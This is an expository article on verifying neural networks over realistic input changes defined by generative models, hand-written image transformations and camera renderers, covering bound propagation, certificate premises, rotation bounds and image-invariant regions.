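# Verifying neural networks over realistic input changes defined by generative models

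## Neural network verification, pixel norm balls and generative models

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. For a network that reads camera images, that set has usually been one photograph and all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. Lighting, weather and camera position change images in other ways, so some researchers describe those changes with a second neural network, a generator, which makes images from a short list of numbers. They then prove that the first network behaves as required on every image the generator makes from a stated range of those numbers. The proof holds for the generator's images, but how far it applies to real photographs depends on how accurately the generator represents the world. The verifier does not check that accuracy.

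### The verification question

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common nonlinear function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The downstream network, f, is the network to be verified. It may be a classifier that names what is in an image, a regressor that estimates a quantity such as distance, or a controller that outputs a steering angle.

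The survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, puts the verification question in one line:

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of inputs and 𝒴 the set of acceptable outputs. For a classifier, an output is acceptable when the required class c has the highest score. It is convenient to work with the margin, the distance by which that score beats its best competitor:

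$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x)$$

The property holds on 𝒳 exactly when the margin is positive at every point of 𝒳.

A verifier can produce a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds at every point of the set, or a counterexample, which is an input in the set at which the property fails. It can also run out of time or precision and give no answer. In the field's annual competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a 150-point penalty, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

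Testing cannot replace proof, even when only one quantity varies. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of rotating an image from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps and checking the classifier at each one. Even if the classifier is correct at 30 degrees and at the next step, 30.00009 degrees, it may misclassify the image at some angle in between.

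### Soundness, completeness and bounds

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches a correct verdict, with no "unknown" answers or false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness alone is also easy, at least under the slightly weaker definition that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use in *No Soundness in the Real World*, which requires only that the verifier report every true property as true. They point out that a search for counterexamples meets this definition if it reports that the property holds whenever it finds none. Achieving both is computationally hard, because the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete and every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

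Most verifiers therefore begin with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce on 𝒳 and possibly others. If everything in this set is acceptable, the proof is complete. If some of it is unacceptable, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the unacceptable outputs.

The usual way to build an over-approximation is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. A toy network shows how it works and where it loses precision. Let the input x range from −1 to 1, let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and let the output be y = a + b. The output is just the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the property to prove is y < 1.5. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for a, the same for b, and so a range of 0 to 2 for y. That range is correct but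 too wide, and the proof fails. (An output of 2 would need x to equal 1 and −1 at the same time, and the intervals keep no record that a and b share an input.)

Stronger verifiers use straight-line bounds instead of plain ranges. When the input v of a ReLU runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) lies above the function over that range, and any line αv with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how the verifier can tune α to get the tightest result. In the toy network, the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving an upper bound of 1, which proves the property. In large networks the terms seldom cancel completely, and the slack from thousands of neurons builds up from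 layer to layer.

Branch and bound reduces the slack by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each one. Even with plain intervals, one split solves the toy problem. For x between −1 and 0, a is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1, and the other half works the same way. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two usual ways to split. The verifier can divide the input set, or it can take a neuron whose input may have either sign and treat the two signs as separate cases. It certifies the property once every part passes and refutes it once any part yields a counterexample. Each round of splits can double the number of parts, so the method is complete only if given enough time.

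The state of the art is to run linear bound propagation inside branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 again did this, on graphics processors. Time is still a limit. When one of the competition's benchmark proposers ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 problems from small image classifiers, 2,994 of them hit the 1,000-second time limit.

Every certificate of this sort is a proof about a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks did. Their attack requires someone to design the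 network to deceive. In an honestly trained network the discrepancy is presumably tiny most of the time, but the usual certificate does not bound it.

### What a norm ball contains

The standard choice for the input set is a norm ball: all inputs within a fixed distance ε of one input x₀.

$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The subscript p specifies how distance is measured. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The maximum norm (p = ∞) is the largest change in any single pixel, so, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, bounding it limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. Norm balls became popular because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. A small ball is a reasonable model of that threat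 and is very simple to describe.

Even under these conditions, certificates are hard to get. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of six image classifiers that its proposer trained specifically for certifiable robustness. One of the six was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. It classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certificate for 66.04% of the test images at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, or two steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. For a network of the same design for a radius of 8/255, these figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

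A norm ball describes ordinary conditions poorly, even when only the brightness changes. For example, the scene in a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might become uniformly brighter or darker by up to 0.1. Ignoring pixels that reach the ends of the scale, the possible images form a line segment described by one number, the brightness shift. The smallest maximum-norm ball around the original that contains them is a 10,000-dimensional cube of radius 0.1. It includes every image in which each pixel changes independently by up to 0.1, and only two of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ corners are uniform shifts. A verifier may therefore fail on this ball because of a speckled pattern that no change in lighting would cause.

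Although the ball is large, it excludes most of the changes that occur in real camera images. If the camera turns so that a sharp black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along that edge change by 1, ten times the ball's radius of 0.1. Thick fog can also shift dark pixels towards grey by far more than 0.1. A ball of radius 1 would include these changes, but it would also include every other image with the same number of pixels. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) observes that the set of rotations of an image is not a norm ball either.

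Changing the norm does not help much. The uniform shift of 0.1 has Euclidean length 10, the same as turning a 10 by 10 patch from black to white, which is enough to erase a small object. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows the same problem with a real photograph labelled "tennis ball" and two altered versions of it. The first alteration is almost invisible and has Euclidean length 24.3, while the second removes the ball and has length 23.2. A classifier that gave the same label throughout a Euclidean ball centred on the original and large enough to contain the first version would also have to label the second "tennis ball".

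Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much the mismatch reduces the range of changes that can be certified. They described changes such as brightness, contrast and hue by one or two numbers each, and placed the formula for the change in front of the classifier as extra layers. With the same kind of verifier, this let them certify ranges about two to three orders of magnitude larger than when they converted the same changes into pixel norm balls. However, the method only works for changes that someone can write a formula for, and nobody has a short formula for changes such as snow on a road sign.

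### Generators, latent vectors and encoders

A generative model learns from example images how to make new ones. Its generator, G, is a network that turns a short vector of numbers, called the latent vector z, into an image. The coordinates of z usually have no meaning fixed in advance, but during training they come to control whatever varies among the examples. Some models also have an encoder, a network that estimates a latent vector for a given image.

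A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a generator together, and its generator goes by the name of decoder. For each training image x the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every latent coordinate, which define a bell-shaped distribution q(z|x). The procedure draws a z from this distribution, and the decoder turns it back into an image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

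The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, which in the common Gaussian version amounts to penalizing squared pixel error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It keeps the encoder's distributions close to a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard normal distribution in each coordinate. As a result, a z drawn from the prior after training will usually decode to a plausible image. When several sharp images would fit, the squared error tends to make the decoder output their blurred average.

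A generative adversarial network (GAN) dispenses with reconstruction. It pits the generator against a second network, the discriminator D, which receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The two train against each other on a single objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

As a GAN trains, the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator gets better at producing images that pass as real. GAN images tend to be sharper than VAE images. However, the objective doesn't require the generator to reproduce every kind of image in the data, so a generator can do well by producing only a few kinds convincingly. This failure, called mode collapse, is a problem for verification because nothing in the proof shows that the other kinds are missing. A basic GAN also has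 no encoder, so finding the latent vector for a particular photograph requires a search.

A conditional GAN gives both networks an additional input, such as a label or a measured quantity. The discriminator judges whether the image is realistic for that label, and the generator has to produce images that fit it. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a conditional GAN on simulated pictures from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position on the runway, its heading error and two latent numbers. The latent numbers are meant to capture the remaining variation, such as how visible the dashes of the centre line are. Conditioning also works for VAEs, and the given quantity can itself be an image. In that case, the generator takes a clear photograph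 and a latent vector and returns the same scene under different light.

Diffusion models produce most of today's photorealistic synthetic images. Training adds random noise to an image in increasing amounts until nothing of the picture remains, and a network learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy image and the noise level. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network between a handful and about a thousand times, removing part of the estimated noise each time. The starting noise is the closest thing to a latent vector, and it has as many numbers as the image, or as the compressed image in models that work on compressed images. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step. Verifying a diffusion model therefore means analyzing a deep stack of repeated networks with a large input, which is much harder than analyzing a small VAE decoder or GAN generator.

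### Joining the generator to the downstream network

The output of a generator is an image, and an image is what the downstream network takes as input. Connecting the two gives the composed network f(G(z)), a single function of the latent vector. The verification question keeps its form with a latent region Z, a set of latent vectors, in place of the set of images:

$$z \in Z \;\Rightarrow\; f(G(z)) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

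The images that G makes from Z form the semantic input region, a set of inputs defined by a meaningful change instead of by pixel distance. Z can be a simple set such as a box or a ball. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a norm ball in the latent space of a conditional VAE, so the ball limits a few numbers that control lighting or blur instead of limiting pixel values. For verification, the generator is just extra layers at the front of the network.

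The reduction in input size can be large. In the runway problem, the controller reads images of 8 by 16 pixels, so it has 128 inputs, while the composed network of Katz and colleagues has four. This helps branch and bound on the input set a good deal, because cutting each of four inputs into ten pieces gives 10,000 parts, while doing the same to 128 pixels gives 10¹²⁸. However, the composed network is deeper than the controller alone, which makes each bound looser, so the proof can still be hard even with a short latent vector.

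The norm ball still has the clear advantage of a formal mathematical definition. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* defends it partly on this ground. It argues that semantic similarity between arbitrary images has no formal definition that a certificate could use, and that if a learned model judges similarity instead, an adversary may fool both that model and the classifier. The argument is about models that judge similarity, but a generator is also learned, so its mistakes carry over to the proof. Wong and Kolter concede that a set learned from data lacks the rigour of a mathematically defined one, and propose measuring how closely it matches real changes.

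In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) verified classifiers joined to conditional VAEs. They say that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but they offer a partial remedy. When verification fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier misclassified a reasonable image or the generator produced a bad one. A successful proof provides no image to inspect, and a generator that never produces heavy snow would make the proof easier to obtain.

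## Semantic input regions and the premises behind their certificates

A certificate for a composed network applies to one set of images, the semantic input region:

$$S = \{G(z) : z \in Z\}$$

Anyone who has the generator's weights and a description of Z can reproduce S exactly, which is impossible for a set defined only by a phrase such as "a stop sign in fog". *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) gives a similar example from driving. Nobody can write "all images with a car 5 metres ahead" as a mathematical condition, because those images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. A verifier can work with "all images that this conditional GAN can produce for a car 5 metres ahead".

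A proof about a generator's outputs is also a proof about the intended inputs if the generator produces exactly those inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, build small networks by hand that do this. One of them outputs every pair of inputs that differ by at most a fixed amount in each coordinate, and no other pairs. A trained generator, however, only approximates the set its developers intended.

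### One image, one physical state, or everything a generator can produce

Published certificates differ a lot in how much they cover. The narrowest kind concerns variations of a single image. Following Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets, Wu and colleagues use the region

$$S(x) = \{G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta\}$$

Here x is a source image, such as a clear photograph of a street sign, and G returns the same scene with more or less snow. Given x, one additional network outputs μ(x), a typical latent vector for that image, and another outputs σ(x), a spread for each latent coordinate. The vector z sets how far to move from μ(x), in units of σ(x), and δ limits the move. The required answer is the known label of x.

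Each certificate of this kind covers only one photographed sign. The radii are also hard to compare. Because σ(x) rescales δ, the same δ could allow a wide range of snow for one photograph and hardly any for another. Wu and colleagues note that the meaning of δ also varies between generators. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still poses the verification problem in this form.

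The latent region can be a line segment instead of a ball. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a head and its mirror image, then took every latent vector on the segment between the two encodings. The decoded images show the head at intermediate angles. They aimed to prove that a classifier, such as one for baldness, gives the same answer for all these images.

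With a conditional generator, the claim can instead cover all images of a given physical state s, such as an aircraft's position and heading. For a set of states B, the property is

$$s \in B,\ z \in Z \;\Rightarrow\; f(G(s,z)) \in \mathcal{Y}(s)$$

The runway problem has no source photograph, and the acceptable outputs depend on the aircraft's state, since an aircraft left of the centre line generally has to steer right. Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the lowest and highest steering commands the controller could give for any state in the cell and any z in Z.

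The broadest generator-based claims cover everything that the generator can produce. Pixel norm balls can also express global claims, but not in the simplest way. As Boetius and Leue point out, a classifier that kept its answer within a small ball around every possible input would have to give the same answer to all of them. (A chain of small steps leads from any image to any other, and the answer could not change at any step.) They describe two workable alternatives. One limits how far the class scores may change within each ball, and the other gives the classifier an extra answer that marks an input as not robust. They also cite work in which other researchers verified global robustness. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, restrict the claim to generated images instead. They train a separate generator G_c for each class c and draw z from a standard normal distribution.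 A classifier is then globally robust, with latent radius r and failure rate η, if for every class

$$\Pr_{z}\big[\, f(G_c(z')) = c \ \text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \|z'-z\| \le r \,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\eta$$

Here f(·) = c means that the classifier predicts c. They use the term "global correctness" for the weaker version, which checks only G_c(z) and not its neighbours.

Their experiments used handwritten digits. One medium-sized classifier correctly labeled 99.76% of the ordinary test images, 99.15% of the images from a GAN trained on the standard digits, and 93.16% of the images from a GAN trained on digits that had also been rotated, sheared and shifted. The classifier's "global" score therefore differed by about six percentage points depending on which GAN was used.

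Fijalkow and Gupta are too confident that the choice of generator makes little difference to the result, provided the generator is good and well trained. They trained two GANs in the same way on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got nearly the same scores from both. But because both halves came from one collection, both GANs would miss whatever that collection lacks. *GREAT Score* (2023) gives a better defence of using a generator at all, arguing that a global evaluation needs some proxy for the true distribution of images unless that distribution is known.

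In 2019, global robustness took too long to check. Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 sampled latent vectors, and each needs its own local robustness check. According to Fijalkow and Gupta, one check on a medium-sized network takes between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At a minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week per classifier. The number of checks is now less of an obstacle, at least for small networks. The α,β-CROWN run described earlier covered 60,000 problems, though none had a generator in front of the classifier.

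### Every latent vector, or a share of them

Reducing computation is one reason to settle for a probability, and another is that some latent vectors produce bad images. A normally distributed z can lie arbitrarily far from zero. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, four of the images were either rubbish or misidentified. A requirement covering every z would be unreasonable because it would hold a classifier to the intended label even on images like these.

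The alternative is to choose a bounded Z that leaves out the bad images and prove the property for every z in it. Katz and colleagues originally let each of their two latent numbers run from −1 to 1. The generator often produced artefacts near the edges, so they cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. They report that the cut barely worsened their measure of how well the generator matched the training images.

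A certificate for 99% of z can be a much weaker safety guarantee than one for every z, because the failing 1% could consist entirely of the densest fog. The percentage also depends on the distribution chosen for z, which may not match how often the conditions occur. On a road through a foggy valley, the camera might record images like the failing 1% every morning.

Fijalkow and Gupta's method estimates the share statistically, by sampling, while Mirman and colleagues compute guaranteed limits on it. They divide the latent line into pieces and add up the fractions of the line covered by pieces on which the classifier provably always gives the required answer. In their worked example, one piece with weight 0.6 passes and the other, with weight 0.4, contains a failure, so the share is guaranteed to be at least 0.6. The same method can prove properties such as "the classifier detects the attribute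 on at least 95% of the line".

Some guarantees use both kinds of claim. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, sample N starting states for a vehicle and check each one against every z. If V of them pass, then with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the sample, the share of all starting states that are safe for every z is at least

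$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\eta}}$$

The evaluation used 2,000 starting states. If all 2,000 passed, the guarantee would cover about 97% of starting states at 95% confidence. Sampling suits starting states because a developer can draw starting positions from driving records, but has no comparable way to sample every kind of light and road surface.

### From the certificate to real fog

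Suppose a classifier identifies traffic signs in photographs from a car's camera, with one class for each sign and another for "no readable sign". Its developer claims that it correctly classifies every photograph the camera could take of a stop sign in fog with a visibility of at least 50 metres. Call this set of real photographs R.

The developer trains a generator on photographs of stop signs in fog and chooses a latent region Z to represent fog down to that visibility. Let R_Z be the set of real photographs taken in the conditions that Z really does represent, which may or may not be the conditions the developer intended. The claim then follows from five premises, where ε is a distance in pixel values:

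1. Proof: f(G(z)) is "stop" for every z in Z.
2. Coverage: every photograph in R_Z lies within ε of G(z) for some z in Z.
3. Margin: for every z in Z, f gives all images within ε of G(z) the same answer as G(z) itself.
4. Label validity: "stop" is the true answer for every image in S and for every real photograph within ε of one.
5. Meaning: Z represents the fog named in the claim, so every photograph in R is also in R_Z.

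These premises are enough to establish the developer's claim. Let x be any photograph in R. By the meaning premise, x is in R_Z. By coverage, some z in Z has G(z) within ε of x. The proof shows that the network answers "stop" for G(z), and by the margin premise it gives the same answer for x. By label validity, "stop" is correct for x. Since x could be any photograph in R, the claim is true.

Ma and colleagues prove a version of the central step for controllers. Let h(s, ω) be the image that the real camera records in state s when the surroundings are ω. Their coverage assumption is

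$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \|h(s,\omega) - G(s,z)\| \le \epsilon$$

The assumption is that, for every combination of state and surroundings, the generator can produce an image within ε of the real one. Under this assumption, they show that if the controller is safe on all images within ε of a generated one, it is safe with the real camera. The theorem is sound, but it assumes this coverage without proving it. They say that in practice coverage depends on having enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator and latent vector.

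### How each premise can fail alone

The proof premise fails if the classifier is wrong at any latent vector in Z. A developer might test fog densities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 on the generator's scale and find the classifier right every time, even though it wrongly outputs "no entry" at 0.63. The other premises don't prevent this error, and the margin premise implies that any real photograph within ε of that generated image gets the same wrong answer.

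Coverage could fail if, for example, all the training photographs were taken in daytime. At night, fog reflects the car's headlights and puts a bright veil across the picture. The developer's claim includes night driving, but no z in Z produces an image within ε of such a picture. The classifier could misread every one of these pictures, and the certificate would be the same.

Coverage can hold while the margin fails. Generated images are often smoother than photographs, which contain grain from the camera sensor. A photograph might differ from the nearest generated image by at most 0.03 in any pixel, within an ε of 0.05, yet the grain might still change the classifier's output to "no entry".

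Label validity fails in the thickest fog that the claim allows. From 80 metres away, the sign may leave no visible trace in the picture, so the correct answer would be "no readable sign", but the developer has required "stop" throughout Z. Verification would then reject a classifier that correctly reports no readable sign and pass one that answers "stop" to a plain grey image. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it extends verification of a driving controller to changes in brightness and motion blur, namely that neither changes the correct action. This is reasonable for mild blur but presumably false once the blur hides the road.

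The meaning premise could fail because of a simple mistake about units. The developer might believe that a fog density of 1 on the generator's scale corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres, when it corresponds to 200 metres. The first four premises can all be true for fog with a visibility of 200 metres or more, but the classifier can still fail at 80 metres, where the developer has claimed it works.

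### Why the verifier normally proves only the first premise

The verifier receives f, G, Z and the required answer. That is enough to settle the proof premise. The margin premise also concerns only f, G and Z, so a verifier could in principle prove it as well. The usual way would be to add a pixel disturbance e to the generated image and prove both premises together:

$$z \in Z,\ \|e\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(G(z)+e) = \text{stop}$$

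The disturbance e is difficult to include because it has as many numbers as the image. In the runway problem, including it would raise the number of inputs from four to 132, losing most of the reduction that made the generator attractive. In 2021, Katz and colleagues left combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work. The theorem of Ma and colleagues includes the disturbance in what the verifier must check.

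Verification takes less computation if we can prove a limit L on how fast the classifier's margin m changes per unit of pixel distance, because it is then enough to show that m(G(z)) is greater than Lε for every z in Z. For a large network, the provable L tends to be far above the rate at which m actually changes, so this method can require a much bigger margin than the classifier has.

The choice of ε is probably the most awkward part of the argument. A larger ε makes coverage easier to satisfy and the margin harder. Even the specially trained classifier described earlier had certificates at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 for only about a third of its test images, and a generator that draws the edge of a sign one pixel too far to the left can exceed that radius many times over. A similar error occurred in the runway problem, where the training image furthest from anything the chosen generator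 could produce differed from its closest match by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Enlarging Z can also improve coverage, but it gives the verifier more to prove and may bring in images for which the required answer is wrong.

Coverage, label validity and meaning all concern real photographs or true answers, and the verifier has no information about either. Meaning must also be settled before coverage, because "every real foggy image lies within ε of a generated one" is not a definite statement until someone specifies which real images Z is supposed to represent. The assumption of Ma and colleagues has the same gap, since the smallest ε that satisfies it depends on which surroundings ω may include.

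*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses an encoder to define the set of real images. In its example, a property has to hold for every face image to which the encoder assigns an angle of less than 30 degrees. A user can later run the encoder on a new image to check whether it falls within the certified range. This makes R_Z a definite set, but it is the intended set only if the encoder measures the angle correctly, which requires a latent coordinate that tracks the angle and little else. For the stop sign, a "fog" coordinate that mostly tracked brightness would group overcast photographs with foggy ones, so coverage would be measured on the wrong photographs.

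## Regions built from image transformations, camera geometry and renderers

When a person writes the image-forming rule by hand, the meaning of each input is known from the start. In a formula that rotates a photograph by θ degrees, for example, θ is the angle. Researchers have written such rules for colour changes, for rotations and shifts of a flat image, and for a camera's view of a three-dimensional scene. Any of these rules can replace the generator in front of the downstream network.

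### Colour changes as network layers

Semantify-NN, the tool that Mohapatra and colleagues built, works best when the formula already has the form of a ReLU network. Brightness and contrast need two parameters, a shift ε_b and a stretch ε_c. A pixel of value x becomes

$$\min(\max(v,0),1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1), \qquad v = (1+\epsilon_c)\,x + \epsilon_b$$

The two sides are exactly equal, so the extra layer produces the brightened images and no others. Hue works in a similar way. It is a position h on the colour wheel, which the tool measures on a scale from 0 to 6. As h goes round the wheel, the weight on the red channel is

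$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-5)$$

This weight starts at 1, falls to 0 between h = 1 and h = 2, and climbs back to 1 between h = 4 and h = 5.

For a small convolutional classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, verification with a pixel norm ball certified an average hue shift of 0.4 degrees on the color wheel. Giving each pixel its own range raised this to 2.8 degrees. Using the hue layer raised it to 24 degrees, and splitting the hue range into parts raised it to 108 degrees. A grid search found misclassifications at 118 degrees on average, so the 108-degree result was close to the best possible.

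Rotation fits this approach less well. As the angle changes, an original pixel contributes to a given position in the rotated image only over a very small range of angles. Its contribution therefore forms a narrow peak, which straight-line bounds capture only loosely. Mohapatra and colleagues found that ordinary splitting would take around 40,000 parts. To reduce the computation, they calculated ranges for many small parts and merged them into one shared set of linear bounds. With 100 of these parts in every half-degree step, they certified a traffic-sign classifier up to 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 33.4 degrees for the grid search. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the figures were 10.7 and 30.8 degrees.

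Some splitting is unavoidable. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier of this type certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel blend of them. A blend of widely separated rotations can look like another class, and a good classifier should then change its answer, which makes the one-pass proof fail.

### A rotating edge crossing one pixel

To rotate an image, a program takes each pixel of the new image, finds the point it came from in the original, and averages the four pixels around that point, with more weight on the nearer ones. This is bilinear interpolation. Suppose the original is black up to column 1 and white from column 2 onwards, counting from the centre. The pixel 10 rows directly above the centre then takes its value from a point 10 sin θ columns across:

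$$p(\theta) = \min(\max(10\sin\theta - 1,\ 0),\ 1)$$

The pixel stays black until 5.7 degrees, brightens while the edge crosses it, and is white from 11.5 degrees. A straight line between its values at 0 and 12 degrees would give 0.5 at 6 degrees, but the true value is 0.05. The sine is nearly straight over this range, so almost all of the error comes from the two corners in the pixel's value curve, where the edge arrives and leaves. The edge crosses pixels further from the centre in a smaller rotation, only about 0.6 degrees for a pixel 100 rows above the centre.

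DeepG, the tool that Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) describe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounds this function as a whole instead of bounding the sine, the interpolation and the other operations one after another. For each pixel it finds one straight line in θ that stays below the true value and one that stays above it. There are three steps:

1. DeepG samples some angles and finds the line that lies as close as possible beneath the sampled values. With samples at 0, 4, 8 and 12 degrees, the line in the example is 0.098θ − 0.39. It is wrong between the samples: at 5.7 degrees it gives 0.17, while the pixel is still black.
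2. It bounds the largest such error. In the example, the gap between the pixel and the line cannot change by more than 0.098 per degree. Checking the gap every 0.1 degrees therefore leaves an uncertainty of at most 0.005. DeepG checks most finely where the error could be largest.
3. It lowers the line by the bound on the error, to about 0.098θ − 0.57.

The same procedure gives an upper line of about θ/12 + 0.04. At 6 degrees, the two lines allow any value from 0.02 to 0.54. Splitting the interval there removes most of this wide range, because the pixel never exceeds 0.05 in the first half. The lines for all the pixels share the same θ, so the verifier can track how the pixels change together, which it couldn't do with a separate range for each pixel.

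DeepG's parameters can describe rotation, horizontal and vertical shifts, scaling, shearing, brightness and contrast changes, or a combination of these. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, it certified 87.8% of the images that the classifier got right, compared with 7.1% for interval ranges. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, it certified 77%, while interval ranges certified none. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, it certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, but verification took 528 seconds per image.

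### Better bounds or more splits

Later tools differ mainly in whether they put more effort into bounding each part tightly or into checking many parts. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduced a verifier that uses plain interval bounds, which are fast enough to compute for a huge number of tiny parts. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead replaces DeepG's single lines with piecewise linear bounds that follow the pixel values more closely.

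Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, kept DeepG's straight lines and rewrote the first and third steps as formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They aim to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, they certified 86% of images with 6-degree steps and 98% with 1-degree steps. The bent bounds had certified 91% with 6-degree steps, at 28.3 seconds per image. The 98% result took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG to reach the same percentage. Part of this 526-fold speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

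But splitting alone is not enough. For 10-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the interval method never certified more than 23% of images, however finely it split the range, on a network where Cohen and colleagues certified 65%. It reached 63% only on a network trained for it. Larger images are still difficult. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a classifier without special geometric training.

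### Camera positions that give identical images

Rotating a flat photograph imitates a camera rolling about its line of sight. But when a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than far ones, and surfaces come into view that the original photograph did not record. Verifying a moving vehicle therefore needs a rule that links its position to the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) calls the lack of such a rule a central challenge for verifying vision-based landing.

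In a synthetic scene, the rule is ordinary computer graphics. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, build scenes from coloured triangles and view them through a pinhole camera, in which light travels in a straight line through one point to the sensor. If a triangle's corner lies a distance x to the side of the camera and z in front of it, it lands in pixel column

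$$a = \left\lfloor \frac{l\,x}{w\,z} \right\rfloor$$

where l is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel, and the brackets mean rounding down. The renderer then fills in each triangle from the pixels that contain its corners. Where triangles overlap, the nearest one colours the pixel.

Because of the rounding, the camera can move without changing the image as long as every corner stays in its pixel. Habeeb and colleagues call a set of positions that produce the same image an image-invariant region. The controller gives the same command throughout the region, so they can run the network once instead of bounding the outputs of its layers. Their algorithm moves the whole region according to that command, cuts the result into new image-invariant regions, and repeats until the vehicle reaches its target or hits something. They prove that the algorithm reports "safe" exactly when every path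 from the starting region is safe.

The regions are tiny, though. One example camera in their paper has a 35-millimetre focal length and 1,920 pixel columns. When it moves 3.7 millimetres sideways, a corner 10 metres away shifts by a whole pixel in the image. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of control steps. They report that the basic algorithm works in scenes of around 100 triangles, and that a version that groups regions with the same command works better in complex scenes. The camera always faces the same way, and the vehicle is a single point that must move forward at every step.

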